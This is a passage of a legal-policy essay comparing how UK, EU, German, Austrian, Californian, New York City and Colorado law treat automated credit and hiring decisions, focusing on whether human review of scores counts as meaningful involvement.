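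The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This puts the regulators' interpretation of "solely" into the statute. Anyone applying the test must also consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This is a small step toward an influence test, since a lender whose employees look at little besides a credit score will find it harder to argue that their involvement was meaningful. But the Act sets no level of profiling at which involvement stops being meaningful, and it lets the government make regulations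 on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

The larger change is that an organisation making a solely automated decision without special category data no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can generally rely on any ordinary legal basis, including its own legitimate interests. It must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The Act still prohibits solely automated decisions that use special category data, with narrow exceptions.

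Suppose a British lender wants a computer to refuse everyone who scores under 40. Under the old law, the lender had to show that automation was necessary for the contract, obtain explicit consent or find a law that authorised it. It can now go ahead if it has the required safeguards in place. Lenders therefore have less reason to add a nominal reviewer just to claim that a human decided. But applicants now have to challenge a refusal to have a human consider it. Those who do not understand the refusal, or are too discouraged to challenge it, will not get the human judgment that the old rule might have required from the start.

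The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version in the summer. According to the law firm Wiggin, the draft sets out a three-step test under which the rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and there is no meaningful human involvement. The draft also gives "decision" a wide meaning, which makes it harder for an organisation to describe a refusal as a mere processing step.

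In recruitment, the ICO expects active and genuine involvement by someone who can change the outcome before it takes effect, according to a commentary published by Chambers. The EU guidelines also require a prior assessment. An applicant's right to ask for human intervention afterwards is a safeguard, but the decision still counts as automated.

Many organisations seem to fall short of this standard. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO examined automated decisions in recruitment with over 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The ICO's (2026) draft impact assessment for the guidance, published in May, also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The group of employers is too small to show how common the problem is across the economy, but the findings suggest that some organisations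 make solely automated decisions without realising it.

### The EU proposal to reword Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as intended to cut business compliance costs. The Commission would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. The three grounds for allowing these decisions would stay the same, so the new wording would mostly settle the old argument about whether people must invoke the right for it to apply.

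The proposed change to the contract exception matters more. It would let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the current guidelines, a lender with enough staff to read every application may struggle to show that it needs to automate refusals. The proposal would remove that difficulty, but the lender would still have to offer human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal. EU law would therefore move toward the UK's approach without going as far.

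The proposal has not become law, so Article 22 keeps its original wording. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that the Parliament must agree its own position before the institutions can negotiate a final text. Agreement may be slow because there are more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy, which the privacy group noyb analysed for *Ranking* (2026).

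Opponents include LDH, which used the current rules to bring the French drivers' complaint. On 19 November it joined a coalition in urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Two days earlier, Turki (2026) reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study had concluded the package would weaken workers' data protection rights. The Commission's case for the contract change is stronger than these general objections allow. A person could make almost any decision given enough time, so it is odd to ask whether a person could have made a particular one. But neither the current nor the proposed wording deals with a human reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software.

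### How a deferential reviewer can remove the protection

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications from people who score under 40. The first lender refuses all of them automatically. The second has trained employees who read every file, have full authority to override the score, and approve ten applicants. They refuse the other 990, as the first lender would have, perhaps for the same reason. If the employees' review counts as meaningful, Article 22 protects all of the first lender's applicants and none of the second's.

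| | First lender: solely automated | Second lender: meaningful review |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a contract, a law or explicit consent under Article 22 | Yes | No |
| Must give meaningful information about the logic | Yes | Good practice, according to the guidelines |
| Must offer human intervention and a chance to contest | Yes, if it relies on a contract or consent | Not under Article 22 |
| Needs a lawful basis and must process data fairly and accurately | Yes | Yes |
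| Must correct inaccurate data | Yes | Yes |
| Must assess the risks of systematic, extensive profiling behind significant decisions | Yes | Yes |

There is a reasonable case for treating the two lenders differently, because the second lender's applicants have already had a person look at their files, and many people refused by a computer would never ask for that. But the second lender's employees may have deferred to the score in hundreds of doubtful cases, as reviewers in several of the experiments did. The applicants would then lose the right to contest the result because of a review that did little for them. Article 22 has no middle category in which stronger machine influence brings more safeguards.

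Defenders of Article 22 can reply that regulators and courts look at what reviewers actually do. Uber's loss in Amsterdam supports this, since the court found too little proof of a real review when Uber described human investigations without evidence that they mattered. The 2026 fine concerned decisions that the authority said involved no people at all. But neither case involved the more difficult situation, in which employees demonstrably read the files and still agree with the software almost every time. It is unclear whether such a review meets the guidelines' requirement of "actual influence."

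The second lender still has other duties under the GDPR. According to the Working Party, the right to correct data covers both the score and the information used to produce it. If the lender relies on its legitimate interests, an applicant can object to the profiling, and the lender must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The duty to carry out an impact assessment also covers decisions not based solely on automated processing, according to the National Law Review. A regulator can therefore demand evidence about the score even if employees make the final decisions.

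These duties soften the effect of falling outside Article 22, but they do not replace the protections the applicant loses. A right to correct data does little for someone whose data are accurate, and the people an impact assessment concerns may never see it. Even the right to an explanation is uncertain, because the GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22. A company may explain other decisions but is not clearly obliged to. In OQ's case, the CJEU avoided this problem by treating the score itself as the decision.

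## When another company's score counts as the decision

After the lender refused OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA's answer did not satisfy her, so in October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken German scoring rules. She appealed to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which doubted SCHUFA's claim that it only supplied information for other companies' decisions. In 2021 the court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result.

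### How the score became the decision

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that the score met each element of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The effect on OQ was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that refusals were nearly automatic.

The second step changed the test most. Because the court treated the score itself as a decision, human involvement is now assessed when SCHUFA calculates the score, rather than when the lender uses it. No employee takes part in the calculation, so the requirement that the decision be solely automated will almost always be met. For credit agencies, the outcome therefore depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, although the wording of Article 22 has not changed.

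Treating an agency's score as a decision partly solves the problem of reviewers who defer to the score. Even if review by employees takes a lender's own decisions outside Article 22, the agency's calculation of the score may well fall within it, and applicants could then demand an explanation from the agency.

It is less clear what happens if the lender built the score itself. The court relied on the involvement of three parties, since a lender generally cannot explain a score it bought. This argument is much weaker when the lender has its own model and can explain the score. But the court also feared that companies would circumvent Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory act, and a lender that builds its own score could do that just as easily.

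### What the agency has to explain

The next case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or good enough reasons for withholding it. The customer then tried to enforce that ruling, which was difficult because nobody knew exactly what the agency had to hand over.

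In February 2025 the CJEU held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to a summary by Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every processing step is enough, because an ordinary person would not understand them. It may be enough to tell customers how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might say that a score of 38 would have been 45 without one unpaid phone bill.

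That helps someone who never had an unpaid phone bill, and it is easier to use than a formula. But it explains only the score, and the agency may not know whether the lender would have approved the loan at a score of 45.

In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court applied a similar standard to SCHUFA. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a consumer with a score of 85.96% whose loan application a lender then rejected. The court found SCHUFA's generic explanation inadequate and required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA give a detailed, individual one.

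SCHUFA has also been replacing its scoring model. According to Blasek (2025), the old system used more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries, so any one score was hard to explain. A simpler model would make explanations easier to write and check, but it would not show how much weight a lender gives the score.

### A refusal within a minute

In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde applied both CJEU judgments to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. Two years earlier, a service company had applied on a man's behalf for an electricity and gas contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within one minute he received a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier's system had looked up his KSV1870 "RiskIndicator", a score where higher is worse. He said his score was 403, and a letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone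 at 400 or above. The supplier offered him a different tariff almost three months later, but by then he had signed a less favourable contract elsewhere. KSV1870 eventually rechecked his score by hand and improved it.

The speed of the refusal was unusually clear evidence that it was automated. The authority reasoned that nobody could check an application, query a database, make a decision and write a message in one minute, and the supplier admitted that no person was involved. KSV1870 argued that it had only sent a recommendation and had no say in the outcome. The authority rejected this argument because the score was a decisive criterion for the refusal, and perhaps the only one.

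The authority concluded that both companies had made automated decisions, but that only the supplier's was lawful. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month. Checking them by hand at half an hour each would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees. The authority considered this unreasonable, so it found that automation was necessary for the contract. The estimate favors the supplier because it assumes that a person would check every application. The supplier could have had people check only the ones its software was about to refuse.

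KSV1870 could not use the same exception because it had no contract with the man and was not seeking one. He had not consented, and the authority found no law that authorised the scoring. Somewhat oddly, the supplier may refuse people automatically because it has too many applications to read, but the agency may not produce the score that those refusals depend on. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* says that most German legal writers do not think using an unlawfully produced score is automatically unlawful. The position changes if the user took part in the illegality or knew about it, and a supplier that has been through a case like this one would find it hard to claim it did not know.

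Both companies had also failed to provide a proper explanation. KSV1870 had told the man that the variables in his score could have a positive, negative or neutral effect, but the authority pointed out that no other effect was possible. It gave both companies four weeks to explain properly, although the agency had claimed that its method was a trade secret.

The campaign group noyb (2025), which represented the man, called the order a win. The ban covers only his data, and only scores used for automated decisions without his consent. But the reasoning would apply to almost anyone KSV1870 scores for a customer that uses a similar system. The Hamburg data protection authority also applied the SCHUFA principles to the financial sector in a 2025 decision, according to *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

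Legislators could solve the agencies' problem by authorising scoring and adding safeguards. The Wiesbaden court noted that Germany's existing law regulates the use of scores and not their creation, so it may not provide this authorisation. A proposed replacement, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, was still a draft in February 2026. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the draft's aim but argued that it would not create legal certainty, and objected to its complete ban on using address data. Such an authorisation would make many scores lawful, but applicants would still need to know whether a score counted as a decision, because their right to an explanation depends on it.

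### A knock-out score and one factor among several

The English version of the SCHUFA judgment uses two phrases for the weight a score must carry. The lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the score plays a "determining role". These differ slightly, because a lender can draw strongly on several things without any of them determining the result alone. In the German version, the test is whether the contract depends on the score *maßgeblich*, which can mean "significantly" or "decisively".

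A knock-out rule is the easiest case. If a lender refuses everyone who scores under 40, whatever their income, the score plays a determining role on almost any reading. PayTechLaw warns banks that using a score this way risks triggering Article 22. It advises banks that want to avoid this to assess each application as a whole, give the score only a supporting role, and document how much weight it had.

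A score with a small formal weight can still decide a case. Suppose a lender awards up to 50 points for income, 30 for low debts and 20 for the agency's score, and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant gets 40 points for income, 15 for debts and 3 for the score. Her total is 58, so the lender refuses her. An average score, worth 10 points, would have raised her total to 65 and got her the loan, even though the score supplies only a fifth of the available points. By contrast, an applicant with no income who fails a knock-out rule might have been refused whatever the agency's score.

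The CJEU did not have to choose between these ways of measuring weight, because the Wiesbaden court had found a pattern across many applications and had already assumed in its question that the lender drew strongly on the score. A court that looks at the pattern will probably detect the knock-out rule but miss the points system. A court that asks what would have happened to the individual applicant could detect both, but it needs evidence about her file and the lender's formula.

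The type of credit matters too. German law requires lenders to consider facts such as income and assets for many loans, and PayTechLaw reports that some courts cite these rules as a reason not to presume that the score decides. It adds that the rules leave more room for argument over very small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases. The Bayreuth Regional Court made a similar distinction in 2025. It thought it highly unusual for a customer to be approved despite a bad SCHUFA result in automated mass-market business, but accepted that other factors may count in large loans.

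### Who has to prove how the lender used the score

An applicant usually sees only a refusal letter, and the agency knows the score but may not know how the lender used it. The lender has the best evidence because it knows both the score and its own rule for using it, but according to PayTechLaw, people had sued only the agency, SCHUFA.

German courts initially disagreed about who should bear this difficulty. The Leipzig Regional Court held in 2024 that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. The court in Bayreuth presumed that a score was decisive because SCHUFA is central to the market and lenders pay for its scores. It found that SCHUFA had not rebutted this presumption and awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. SCHUFA said it would appeal both judgments.

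Higher courts placed the burden on the claimant. Munich's higher regional court, OLG München (2025), required claimants to show that a particular company's decision about them rested at least decisively on the score. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), an order from another higher regional court, is stricter. It limits claims to automated decisions that take legal effect directly, without a third party independently intervening. This limit is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment, where a bank received the score and issued the refusal, unless a bank that follows the score mechanically does not count as intervening independently.

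Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires a specific decision. A mail-order company looked up a man's score in 2019. A lower court found that a bad score could lead the company's system to refuse purchases by invoice or instalments, and ordered the agency to explain its scoring. The agency objected that it should not have to do so merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some point" have contributed to an automated decision. In June 2026 the higher court set the ruling aside because the lower court had not established whether the company made such a decision about this man or how it affected him.

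The agency has a fair point. Under Article 22 it needs an exception before it calculates the score, but whether the score counts as a decision depends on what the recipient does later. The same score could be a decision if it goes to an energy supplier that applies a cut-off, but only information if it goes to a bank that studies the whole file.

Still, agencies know something about how customers use their scores. LG Bayreuth (2025) notes that SCHUFA adjusts its basic score to the customer's industry and the type of transaction. An agency could also require customers by contract to disclose whether they use a cut-off. A presumption like Bayreuth's would give it a reason to ask, while under the Munich rule it is better off knowing as little as possible.

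Another possible solution is to name both the agency and the supplier, as the KSV1870 complaint did. The supplier then had to describe its process, and its statements provided much of the evidence against the agency. Applicants who complain only about the agency may never get that evidence.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four SCHUFA cases and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the right to more detail about the calculation depends on whether a company relied decisively on the score in its contract decision. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, adds that SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

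Easier proof would help people whom a lender has already refused, but not someone who wants to understand a poor score before applying for a mortgage, since no lender has yet relied on that score. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), the lawyer Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is rebuilding its model. The new model's scores will raise the same question about when an applicant may ask for an explanation.

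## California and New York City: does the system replace human judgment

California's and New York City's rules apply only if a tool takes over enough of a person's judgment. The business using the tool is the first to decide whether it does, and often nobody else can check. This approach relies on a lender or employer being able to find out how its own staff use the software it buys. A credit agency, by contrast, may not know how a lender used its score.

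### What a person must do under California's rules

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, left the rules on automated decisions to a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The agency's board adopted them in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make most of their money from selling or sharing personal data.

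The regulations define ADMT as technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. "Substantially" suggests a question of degree, but the regulations define the whole phrase as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". A person counts as involved only if they meet three conditions:

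1. They know how to interpret and use the output.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If one condition is missing, the tool is ADMT. An employee who refuses every loan applicant scoring under 40 without opening the file does not meet the second condition. An employee who reads each file, understands the score and still refuses all of them probably meets all three, because no condition requires the reviewer to have ever departed from the output. The test in the EU guidelines on Article 22 is slightly stricter because it also covers whether the review actually influenced the result.

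The answer can differ between two candidates in the same hiring round. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager in the UK who weighs up one candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another with a click because of a low score. Under California's conditions, only the rejected candidate would have been subject to ADMT. That is the right result, but the candidate would struggle to prove that the manager clicked without weighing anything else.

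The decision must also be "significant", which means it provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or health care. A business that uses ADMT for one of these decisions must tell people beforehand how the tool works and what happens if they opt out. It must also either let them opt out or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer doesn't have to offer either if a hiring tool only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. People can also ask how the tool processed their data and what it produced. But the CPPA dropped a proposed duty to notify people of adverse decisions, so a rejected applicant has to remember the earlier notice and ask.

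A business that puts a competent reviewer in place must still assess the risks of some activities, such as processing sensitive data or systematically observing job applicants to infer their ability. The agency can demand the assessment report within 30 days. This gives the regulator some information about tools outside the ADMT definition, but applicants do not receive it.

### From "facilitate" to "replace"

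California's early drafts covered far more. The CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (July 2024) defined ADMT to include technology used to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". The last phrase applied if the output was a key factor in a person's decision. The human resources association SHRM quotes the draft's example of a score that a reviewer "uses as a primary factor". Under that wording, the employee who reads every file but gives the score the most weight would have been using ADMT.

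Businesses objected, and one comment in the CPPA's rulemaking record argued that "automated decisionmaking" is a term of art from European privacy law that refers only to solely automated decisions. But the European rule, unlike the California phrase, contains the word "solely". Still, the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace" in May 2025. The governor, Gavin Newsom, had written that he was "pleased to learn" of the board's plan to narrow the rules. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the result as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025).

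According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency wanted to simplify compliance, match other jurisdictions more closely and concentrate "at this time" on a higher-risk use, one without any human involvement. The first two reasons are plausible. The third assumes that a reviewer lowers the risk, but whether that happens depends on the reviewer. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people with full freedom to choose still followed racially biased recommendations.

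An early CPPA draft gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to decide which employees to dismiss, and counted this as using ADMT. The final regulations omit the example. They still apply if the business relies on the spreadsheet alone to make such decisions, but not if a competent manager reviews the resulting list and can change it.

The CPPA (2024) made a preliminary estimate in July 2024 that the ADMT requirements would cost about $1.43 billion. A month later, the CPPA (2024) estimated that the whole package, which also includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. Privacy World reports that after the May 2025 revision the agency projected savings of 64% overall and 83% on ADMT. An 83% cut to the July 2024 figure would leave about $240 million.

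The new definition explains only part of that cut. The same revision removed behavioural advertising and some kinds of monitoring from the ADMT rules. It also dropped duties to test certain tools for error and discrimination, so part of the saving comes from businesses that remain covered having to do less.

The estimates are much less informative about how many businesses use ADMT. The July 2024 figures used an upper bound of 52,326 businesses, as did the CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for the final rules, which put the cost of the whole package at $4.8 billion over ten years. That upper bound is the number of businesses under the privacy law, so it did not fall when the definition narrowed.

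The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* records that some businesses thought even the final wording too broad. The agency disagreed but reserved the right to revisit the definition. At the final vote, board member Alastair Mactaggart also signaled that it could change, saying "nothing is written in stone", according to the IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

### New York City's three kinds of substantial assistance

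New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion, but it has applied since July 2023, so there is a record to examine. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish the audit and tell candidates about the tool, but it does not have to offer them another way to apply unless a different law requires one.

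The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter takes seriously could substantially assist a decision. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the phrase more narrowly in its 2023 rules. An employer's use of a score, ranking or similar simplified output is covered only if the employer:

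- relies on it alone, with no other factors considered;
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion; or
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

New York City's test is still wider than California's in one respect, because it can cover a tool, such as software that scores job applicants, even if a competent person makes the decision.

| How the employer uses the score | New York City | California |
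|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone under 40 | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter rejects everyone under 40 without opening the files | Covered | Covered |
| A trained recruiter with full authority gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interview and experience 30% each | Covered | Not covered |
| The same recruiter gives the score 30%, and the interview and experience 35% each | Not covered | Not covered |
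| A low score overrules a recruiter who wants to hire the applicant | Covered | Covered, because the recruiter cannot change the decision |

The second part of New York's definition depends on how an employer divides up its criteria. If the employer in the third row combined the interview and experience into one "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the score would no longer be the most heavily weighted criterion. Read literally, the rule would stop applying even though no applicant's result had changed. Few recruiters work with explicit percentages. An employer whose staff form an overall impression has to guess which factor weighed most, and has good reason to guess that it was not the software.

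### Why outsiders rarely see an audit

If an employer in New York City concludes that its tool carries too little weight for the law to apply, it does not need to commission an audit, publish one or tell candidates about the tool. It does not have to file its reasoning anywhere, and the city keeps no central collection of audits. A job seeker who finds no audit or notice on the employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, gives it little weight or is breaking the law.

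Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, measured the result a few months after the law took effect. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered leading internships. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything missed.

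| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for a case in which an outsider can verify neither compliance nor a violation, so these figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. Employers of Cornell graduates are also not typical of employers in the city.

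Some employers' statements suggest that they misunderstood the test. Several told job seekers that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which would matter under Article 22 but does not by itself exempt them from the New York law. Another employer published an audit along with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The published audits also show suspiciously good results. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the most selected group. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt a closer look for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, would fail to meet that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

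An employer with a bad audit has a financial reason to keep it private. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a poor result is legal, but a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination suit. The city fines employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A large discrimination case could cost much more, so for some employers, deciding that the tool is not covered may be the cheapest way to avoid creating the evidence.

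The law has had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The journalist Hilke Schellmann therefore went slightly too far when she described the law to SHRM as "absolutely toothless", but she correctly identified employers' wide discretion as the problem.

### The state's audit of the city

Weak enforcement made this worse. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one instance of potential non-compliance. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found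 17 instances that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

More careful checking can evidently find more problems, but the department had particular trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those are the employers whose own view of the tool matters most. A complaint-based system can do little about them, because applicants who do not know that software scored them have no reason to complain. The department agreed to most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even an energetic inspector would still have to establish how much weight a recruiter gave a score months earlier.

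### Discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

US discrimination law can apply to the same software whether or not it replaced anyone's judgment. Under disparate impact theory, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that. A scoring tool can be such a practice whether it decides alone or only advises a recruiter.

The leading test case is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, in a federal court in California. He alleged that its recommendation system screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. He argues that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that rejected him. He does not claim that it was or would have become his employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes.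 New York City's law, by contrast, places duties on employers, not vendors.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, a group that may number millions. Workday's customers may have used its recommendations differently, but the court did not consider this a reason to refuse collective treatment at such an early stage (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Those differences could determine whether Local Law 144 applies to a particular customer.

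Joining the case also requires much less of applicants. According to court papers, they need to know only that they were over 40 and applied through Workday's platform, and an independent administrator then finds out whether the employers had switched on the AI features. The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

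The system's influence still matters in such a case, but as something to prove at trial. If employers had ignored Workday's recommendations, the recommendations could hardly have caused the rejections. The parties can argue about this after the claimant has got into court, using internal records. Under an influence test, by contrast, the business decides privately whether the system influenced the decision, and deciding that it didn't can prevent anyone from seeing the records.

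Workday has argued that federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts outside California have taken that view. The claims against Workday have nonetheless survived motions to dismiss, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, and they now include sex discrimination as well as race, disability and age. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Mobley's separate request to represent a class was still pending when Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* appeared.

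Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many similar cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early on, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That leaves much of the enforcement to private claimants, who need money and patience. Discrimination law also doesn't help an applicant whom a tool rejected because of a plain error unrelated to any protected characteristic. A notice or a right of appeal could help that person within weeks.

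### Whether a narrow test is worth its gaps

The best argument for California's approach is certainty. A business that trains its reviewers, gives them authority and writes down what they must read can be fairly sure whether the rules apply to it. It cannot easily work out how many decisions a score changed. CCIA complains that Colorado's lower threshold gives businesses no objective signs to look for, and expects some to comply needlessly and others to break the rule by mistake.

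CCIA also argues that broad coverage can hurt the people a law is meant to protect. If every shift change requires a notice and a right to human review, staff will have less time to review the case of someone who has lost a job. This is a reasonable concern about minor decisions, but a legislature can address it by covering only serious ones, as California does. It is a weaker reason to deny protection to a rejected job applicant because a recruiter looked at the file.

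A narrow test can also encourage better behaviour. An employer that wants to stay outside the New York law can give its software less weight, and a California lender can train its reviewers properly. If they really do this, applicants benefit even without a notice or audit.

A cursory human review may bring the same legal benefit as a careful one. Suppose a California employer has software score 10,000 applications and pays trained recruiters to spend two minutes on each. That takes about 333 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for one person. If the recruiters have authority over the decision and glance through the other documents, the employer can claim that they reviewed and analysed the relevant information. It then owes no ADMT notice, opt-out or appeal, even if the recruiters accept every recommendation. The CPPA could argue that two minutes of skimming is not analysis, but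 it would first have to learn about the process and obtain evidence of what the recruiters did.

Wright and colleagues would remove this incentive by basing the New York law's coverage on the purpose of the system. Any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would therefore pay for audits of little value, on tools their recruiters mostly ignore. The burden need not be large, because the city already lets employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data for an audit. That burden seems acceptable for a duty to test software and publish the results. The same test is less clearly right for individual appeals, because an appeal is of little use to someone whose application a recruiter has already considered properly.

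## Colorado: more than a trivial factor

Colorado's legislature set a lower threshold than California's, so a Colorado employer may owe a rejected applicant an explanation even if a trained recruiter made the decision. The practical difference between the two thresholds depends on rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted only in November 2026.

### From a "substantial factor" to material influence

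Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, applied to AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care. The state never implemented it. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions from 1 January 2027.

Lawyers have called the new approach narrower for different reasons. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, describes a "decidedly narrower" framework because the new act drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. These changes reduce what each covered business must do, but a law can do that while covering more businesses. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace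 the Colorado AI Act*, compares the thresholds for coverage. Under the 2024 test, a system only had to assist with a decision and be capable of altering it. The new test requires an actual effect on the outcome, which the analysis describes as a higher threshold.

Someone who reads the new wording literally could fairly call it wider, though, because a "substantial" factor sounds weightier than one that is merely more than trivial. Business groups also thought it wide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objects that the act's main definitions are broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU.

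Under the new act, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" in that decision and it affects the outcome. The act's examples of affecting the outcome include scoring, ranking or classifying people, recommending a result, limiting the options, and changing the decision process in some other meaningful way.

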